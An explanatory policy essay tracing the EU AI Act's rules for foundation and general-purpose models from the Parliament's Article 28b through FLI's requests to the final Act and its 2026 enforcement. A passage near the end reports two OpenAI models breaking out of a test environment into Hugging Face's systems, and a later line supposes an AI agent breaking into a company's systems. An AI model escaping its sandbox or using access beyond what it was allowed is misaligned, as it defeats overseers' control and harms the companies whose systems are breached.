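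The small firm would be the provider of the recruitment tool. The bill treats software that screens or filters job applications as high-risk if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A firm that thought its tool posed no such risk would have to explain why to the national authority, which would have three months to object. If the tool was high-risk, the firm would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, assess the tool's conformity itself, sign a declaration, affix a CE mark and register the tool, naming the foundation model it was built on.

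The firm could rely on Article 28a, the rule against unfair contract terms, in its dealings with the model company. The rule covered any term that shifted fines from one party to the other, but it protected the firm only if the firm had tried and failed to negotiate a change to the term. The model company would have to prove that it had not imposed the term.

The employer would be the "deployer", the Parliament's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. It would have to follow the system's instructions, put a qualified person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it was using the tool. It would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A rejected applicant who believed the decision had harmed them could ask the employer for an explanation.

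Suppose the tool ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower, and the bias comes from the language model. The small firm would be responsible for the tool. The model company would have broken Article 28b only if its checks and corrections for bias had fallen short of what was "appropriate". The model company could therefore have complied even though the tool did not, and the small firm could do little except filter the results or switch to another model. The Parliament gave the firm much more information but left it with most of the liability.

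### How existing models measured up in June 2023

The day after the Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models tested existing models against the draft in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023). They counted 22 requirements for foundation model providers and assessed the 12 they could check from public information. Three of these concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

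The researchers scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The ten included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face with its research partner BigScience, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha. Two researchers scored every provider independently, with substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the final scores.

BLOOM, the open model from Hugging Face and BigScience, came first with 36 points, according to Tech Brew (2023). Google's PaLM 2 received 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 25%, or fewer than 12 points.

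Many providers did badly in the same four areas:

- **Copyright.** Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data.
- **Energy and computing.** They reported energy use and emissions inconsistently.
- **Risk mitigation.** Many listed risks, but relatively few described their countermeasures or how well these worked. None explained why it could not mitigate the risks that remained.
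- **Testing.** They rarely measured how their models performed under malicious use, or how robust they were.

Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, told Axios that because information on risk mitigation was missing, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023). A developer that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would score badly, so the results are better evidence about disclosure than about safety. Bommasani and colleagues also left out some of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside, and they acknowledged that this made compliance look easier than it was.

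Providers of open and closed models lost points on different requirements. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, received 19 of 20 points for data and computing, while Google received 11 of 12 for deployment. The researchers concluded that compliance was feasible, partly because a provider that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face/BigScience on every requirement would score 42. That is a little optimistic, since it combines one provider's openness with the other's control over its customers. But most of the missing points were for information that the companies already had or could easily have collected, so it seems they could have done much better.

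These scores describe only June 2023, and the researchers have since added a warning that the law and company practices have changed considerably. They also took part in the debate; Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the group engaged extensively with EU legislators in the months after the test.

### Objections from companies

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives asked the EU to revise the text, Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the founders of Mistral AI, a new French model developer. In their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they complained that the Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They predicted that disproportionate costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe.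 They wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body that could adapt them quickly.

The Parliament had already given its main answer in the recitals, which said that companies building on a model cannot control how it was made, so its developer must take on some duties, though lighter ones than those for high-risk systems. The executives wrote that "safety testing prior to the introduction of new models" must be enforced, which is also a duty that applies regardless of use. Their disagreement with the Parliament was therefore mostly about how much detail to put into law. They gave no estimate of costs. Their point about proportion was stronger, because Article 28b gave a start-up such as Mistral the same list of duties as Google.

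Industry was divided. Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach to the Council's. For a company that sold access to large models, a separate, shorter list of requirements was probably preferable to the high-risk requirements.

### Objections from open-source developers

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, sent MEPs *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* before they adopted the text. The letter argued that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws and that small firms can build on them without depending on a few large suppliers. It warned that treating all foundation models as high-risk could make open-source development in Europe impossible, and asked for different rules for open models than for closed models sold as a service.

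The MEPs did not treat foundation models as high-risk, which answers part of the objection, but they refused the distinction LAION wanted between open and closed models. Their reasoning is understandable, because bias in an open model reaches downstream products just as bias in a closed one does. Stanford's results suggest that open developers would have found the disclosure duties fairly easy. They would have had more trouble with duties lasting throughout a model's lifecycle, because a developer cannot recall or update copies others have downloaded.

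Stability AI, which develops the image generator Stable Diffusion, pointed out a contradiction in the adopted text in its response, *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. Under recital 12b, making open-source AI components available in an open repository should not count as placing them on the market, but the binding articles excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption. An independent researcher who shared an improved version of an existing model could not be sure which rule applied. Stability AI thought a company with a compliance department might manage the duties, but hobbyists and independent researchers probably could not.

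Its solution was to apply Article 28b only to models used, or intended for use, in high-risk systems. This would again make the rules depend on a model's purpose, a problem the Parliament had tried to avoid, because the developer of a general model often does not know how it will be used. Stability AI partly addressed this by proposing that high-risk systems could use only models that complied with Article 28b. This would have protected the small firm in the recruitment example, though the firm would have had fewer models to choose from. That seems a reasonable compromise for small open-source projects, but it would have done less about risks outside the high-risk list, such as the use of a model to write malware.

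### The objection that the article was too weak

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, by contrast considered the requirements too weak without outside assessment, because providers would be judging their own models.

The European Parliament wrote in recital 60h that expertise in assessing the conformity of foundation models was lacking and that "third-party auditing methods are still under development". In the meantime, it expected developers to rely on internal methods such as model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues also found that standards for evaluating these models were unfinished. Without agreed tests, auditors would have had little to certify beyond the provider's paperwork.

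This is a good argument for delaying compulsory audits, but a weaker one for omitting them. The MEPs had written an energy-use duty that would take effect once the standards were ready, and they could have done the same for outside assessment. Instead, they asked the Commission and the AI Office to review the rules for foundation models periodically.

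## FLI's requests compared with the Parliament's text and the final law

FLI did not accept the Parliament's reasons for leaving out compulsory outside assessment. In July 2023, a month after the plenary vote, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) called the duties in Article 28b "promising and pertinent" but asked the trilogue negotiators to add several things that the MEPs had omitted or removed.

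### The July 2023 requests

FLI's broadest request was for Article 28b to apply as a single set of rules to every general-purpose AI system, with foundation models and generative AI as sub-types. It feared that a law written around ChatGPT would miss later systems that plan ahead or act by themselves. One of its examples was a language model that chemists had adapted to synthesise molecules.

Brakel and Uuk again asked for outside assessment through the notified-body procedure in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper. They described auditors who would test a model for dangerous capabilities and possible use as a weapon, and who would certify it only if the developer could show adequate safeguards, but the procedure they requested would mainly have checked paperwork. FLI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged the need for independent audits before release, but it did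 not answer the MEPs' objection that the expertise for such assessments was lacking.

The customer checks would have gone into a new paragraph 5. A provider would ask its business customers how they intended to use and modify the system, then check regularly that they were using it as declared. If it found a risk, it would have to ask the customer to change course, restrict or withdraw access, or take other appropriate action. These checks were lighter than the version MEPs had dropped in the spring, since they required no identity documents or signed promises.

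Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to be a small burden because they would "likely only apply to a select number of customers", but their draft paragraph contained no such limit. Their definition of general-purpose AI also explicitly included open-source software, so the proposal conflicted with open-source release just as the April draft had.

FLI also wanted developers to tell the AI Office about their release plans for systems still under development, and to build systems that keep automatic logs. Customers would report any risks they noticed to the developer. FLI also asked the negotiators to delete the Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. It argued that large companies would use the exemption to leave small ones with all the compliance work. This is a fair account of the incentive, however a court might have interpreted the exemption's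 good-faith condition.

### Would Claude have escaped Article 28b?

FLI argued against a separate category for foundation models. It warned that if only those models carried the extra duties, a developer might bar European small firms from building on its system so that it would no longer count as a foundation model. For example, FLI's table of leading systems classed GPT-4 as a foundation model but not Claude, on the grounds that Anthropic sold Claude only as a stand-alone product.

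The adopted text, however, defined a foundation model by its training, its design and whether it "can be adapted" to many tasks, regardless of whether the developer lets other companies adapt it. Article 28b(1) also applied whether a model was "provided as a standalone model or embedded in an AI system". The model behind Claude met the European Parliament's definition as clearly as GPT-4 did, and Anthropic could not have avoided the rules by refusing customers. FLI was also wrong about Claude's availability, because Anthropic had offered it to other companies through an API since March 2023.

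The mistake may come from the Parliament's recitals, which justify the duties largely by the weak position of downstream companies. A model without downstream customers does not raise that problem, but the MEPs' definition does not require a model to have them.

FLI's complaint about the phrase "broad data at scale" was better. A model had to meet every part of the definition, so one that learned general skills mainly in a simulated environment might have fallen outside Article 28b however capable it was. Its developer could have argued for this reading, though a regulator could have replied that simulated experience is also data. In 2023 the problem was still hypothetical for the main commercial models, which were all trained on enormous collections of text. FLI proposed dropping the phrase and defining these models by their generality and the tasks they can perform, which would have closed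 the gap with few drawbacks. The final Act does something similar, mentioning large amounts of training data as an example and not as a condition.

### The requests and the texts side by side

The table tracks seven requests in FLI's 2022 paper through to the final Act. In the last column, "systemic-risk models" are the most capable models, to which the Act applies stricter rules.

| Request | FLI, May 2022 | Draft of 14 April 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | FLI, July 2023 | Final Act |
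|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks or misuse | Assess foreseeable misuse | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Same as April | Extend to all general-purpose AI | Systemic-risk models only |
| Robustness | Meet Article 15 in full | Appropriate predictability, safety and cybersecurity | Same as April | Extend to all general-purpose AI | Testing and cybersecurity, for systemic-risk models only |
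| Downstream information | Instructions and safety information | Extensive documentation and instructions | Same as April | Extend to all general-purpose AI | Yes, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Registration | EU database | EU database | EU database | Extend to all general-purpose AI | No database entry, but developers notify the Commission of systemic-risk models |
| Reassessment of new risks | Regular checks | Incident monitoring and customer sampling | No separate duty | Regular customer checks and logs | Systemic-risk models only |
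| Outside assessment | Notified body | Independent experts | Independent experts, optional | Notified body | Not required |
| Customer checks | Not requested | Yes, with identity documents | No | Yes, without identity documents | No |

FLI made six of these requests in 2022, and four have a counterpart in the June text. Those four are the least distinctive, because the Commission's original proposal already required the makers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, supply instructions and register their products. MEPs drafting duties for foundation models could have taken all four from that proposal rather than from FLI.

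A match on an unusual request would be better evidence, but in June the Parliament adopted neither of FLI's most unusual requests, the notified body and the customer checks.

FLI may also have taken wording from Parliament's drafts. In the April *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, the customer checks "should include capturing downstream providers' intended and actual uses". In FLI's July paragraph, the checks "should include capturing downstream deployers' intended uses". The wording is too close to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that FLI had seen the April draft and was trying to restore a clause the MEPs had deleted. FLI could also have suggested the wording before April and then reused it, and comparing the two texts cannot settle which happened.

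### The attempt to exempt foundation models

The rules for foundation models nearly disappeared from the bill in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct and "model cards", short documents in which developers describe their own models. A year earlier, these governments had backed the Council's position that the high-risk requirements should extend to general-purpose AI, so this was another reversal. FLI presumed that they wanted to protect two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI.

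FLI answered with a public statement, *Protect the EU AI Act*, which argued that the law should treat models as products because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them. FLI wrote that model cards were already in wide use and relied on developers' own assessments. It argued against codes of conduct by noting that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It also noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had objected, on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, to putting a disproportionate burden on firms that build applications.

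X is a strong example. But FLI exaggerated when it wrote that the three governments would exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since the governments had described the codes as mandatory and left open the possibility of later sanctions. FLI also emphasized compulsory outside testing more than the Parliament had, while praising the Parliament's list of information for registration as "a comprehensive solution".

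The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept binding rules for all developers of general-purpose models and set stricter rules for a small group of them.

### Articles 51 to 55

The final Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models" and drops the term "foundation model". Five articles contain the main rules:

- **Article 51** classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". It presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.
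- **Article 52** requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it.
- **Article 53** applies to all developers. They must keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties.
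- **Article 54** requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, again with an exception for open-source models without systemic risk.
- **Article 55** applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

FLI thus got a single category of general-purpose model, but with the two levels of duties it had warned against. It had argued that developers would change their business model to escape the heavier duties. A threshold based on computing power does not create that incentive, although a developer might train a model just below the threshold. The final Act gives computing power a much larger role than the Parliament had wanted, which was for the AI Office to monitor large training runs without attaching any duties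 to them.

The final law regulates smaller models much more lightly than Article 28b would have. In the recruitment example, Article 28b would have required the model company to examine its training data for bias and reduce it. Under Article 53, a company whose model is below the systemic-risk level has to describe any methods it used to detect bias, but the article doesn't require it to correct what it finds. FLI's 2022 case for regulating these systems had relied on this kind of inherited flaw. The public also gets less information, because the detailed documentation now goes to authorities and customers instead of a public database.

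The Council's exemption does not apply to the duties on models. A limited version remains in Article 25, which covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to help them with information and documentation, but not if it has clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way.

Article 52 partly meets FLI's request for advance notice, since a developer may know well before release that a model will cross the threshold. But the developer must notify the Commission that the model exists or is coming, and need not give a release date.

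### What applies in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show compliance. The code differs from those FLI criticized in 2023 because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. According to the Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

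The code also gets closer than the Act to FLI's request for outside assessment. It asks developers of systemic-risk models to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found. Other commitments cover how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one that requires developers to say who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance, and to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The study focuses mostly on how these roles are allocated because it found that, more than a year after the code appeared, this was what most needed clarifying.

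For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Parliament's text set a lower cap of 2% and left fines to national authorities. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

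Regnier also said the Act was "fully enforced", which is true only of some parts. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

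Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay, as the Commission proposed it, did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The amending law strengthened the AI Office, which is now part of the Commission. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office has sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The Commission can therefore already enforce duties on a company that makes a language model, but a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on that model has another year before the high-risk rules apply.

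The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By then it already had a difficult case, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

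The Act may not cover such incidents at all, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model under test. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks arising from a model's development, but that article applies only if the model falls within the definition or belongs with one already on the market.

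### What Benifei and FLI say is missing

Benifei's first complaint is about enforcement. The MEP said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also covered complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare.

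In November, Pour Demain and two other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Uuk summarised their letter in FLI's newsletter and did not list FLI among the senders. The groups' complaint is similar to FLI's in 2023 about companies policing themselves, but they want the EU to check the companies, whereas FLI wanted notified bodies to do so before release.

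The other gap is compensation. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer, but the fine does not compensate the victim. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault in court, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. One of Benifei's meetings with FLI in early 2025 was about this proposal. A revised EU law on defective products will cover software from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not use it to seek compensation if an AI agent broke into its systems.

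For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Uuk and Benifei about this in October. Uuk said that several MEPs, including Benifei and Voss, saw gaps in the law, and that neither the public nor European businesses were "totally protected" when large companies run experiments that cause harm. Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and the case for a new European approach. FLI had recommended strict liability for developers in April 2023, so it and Benifei now agree at least that liability needs legislation.

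Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. It may prove enough to prevent harm, since the Commission has barely begun to use its powers, but it was never designed to compensate victims. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green MEP who supports the rules said that people never call a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house.
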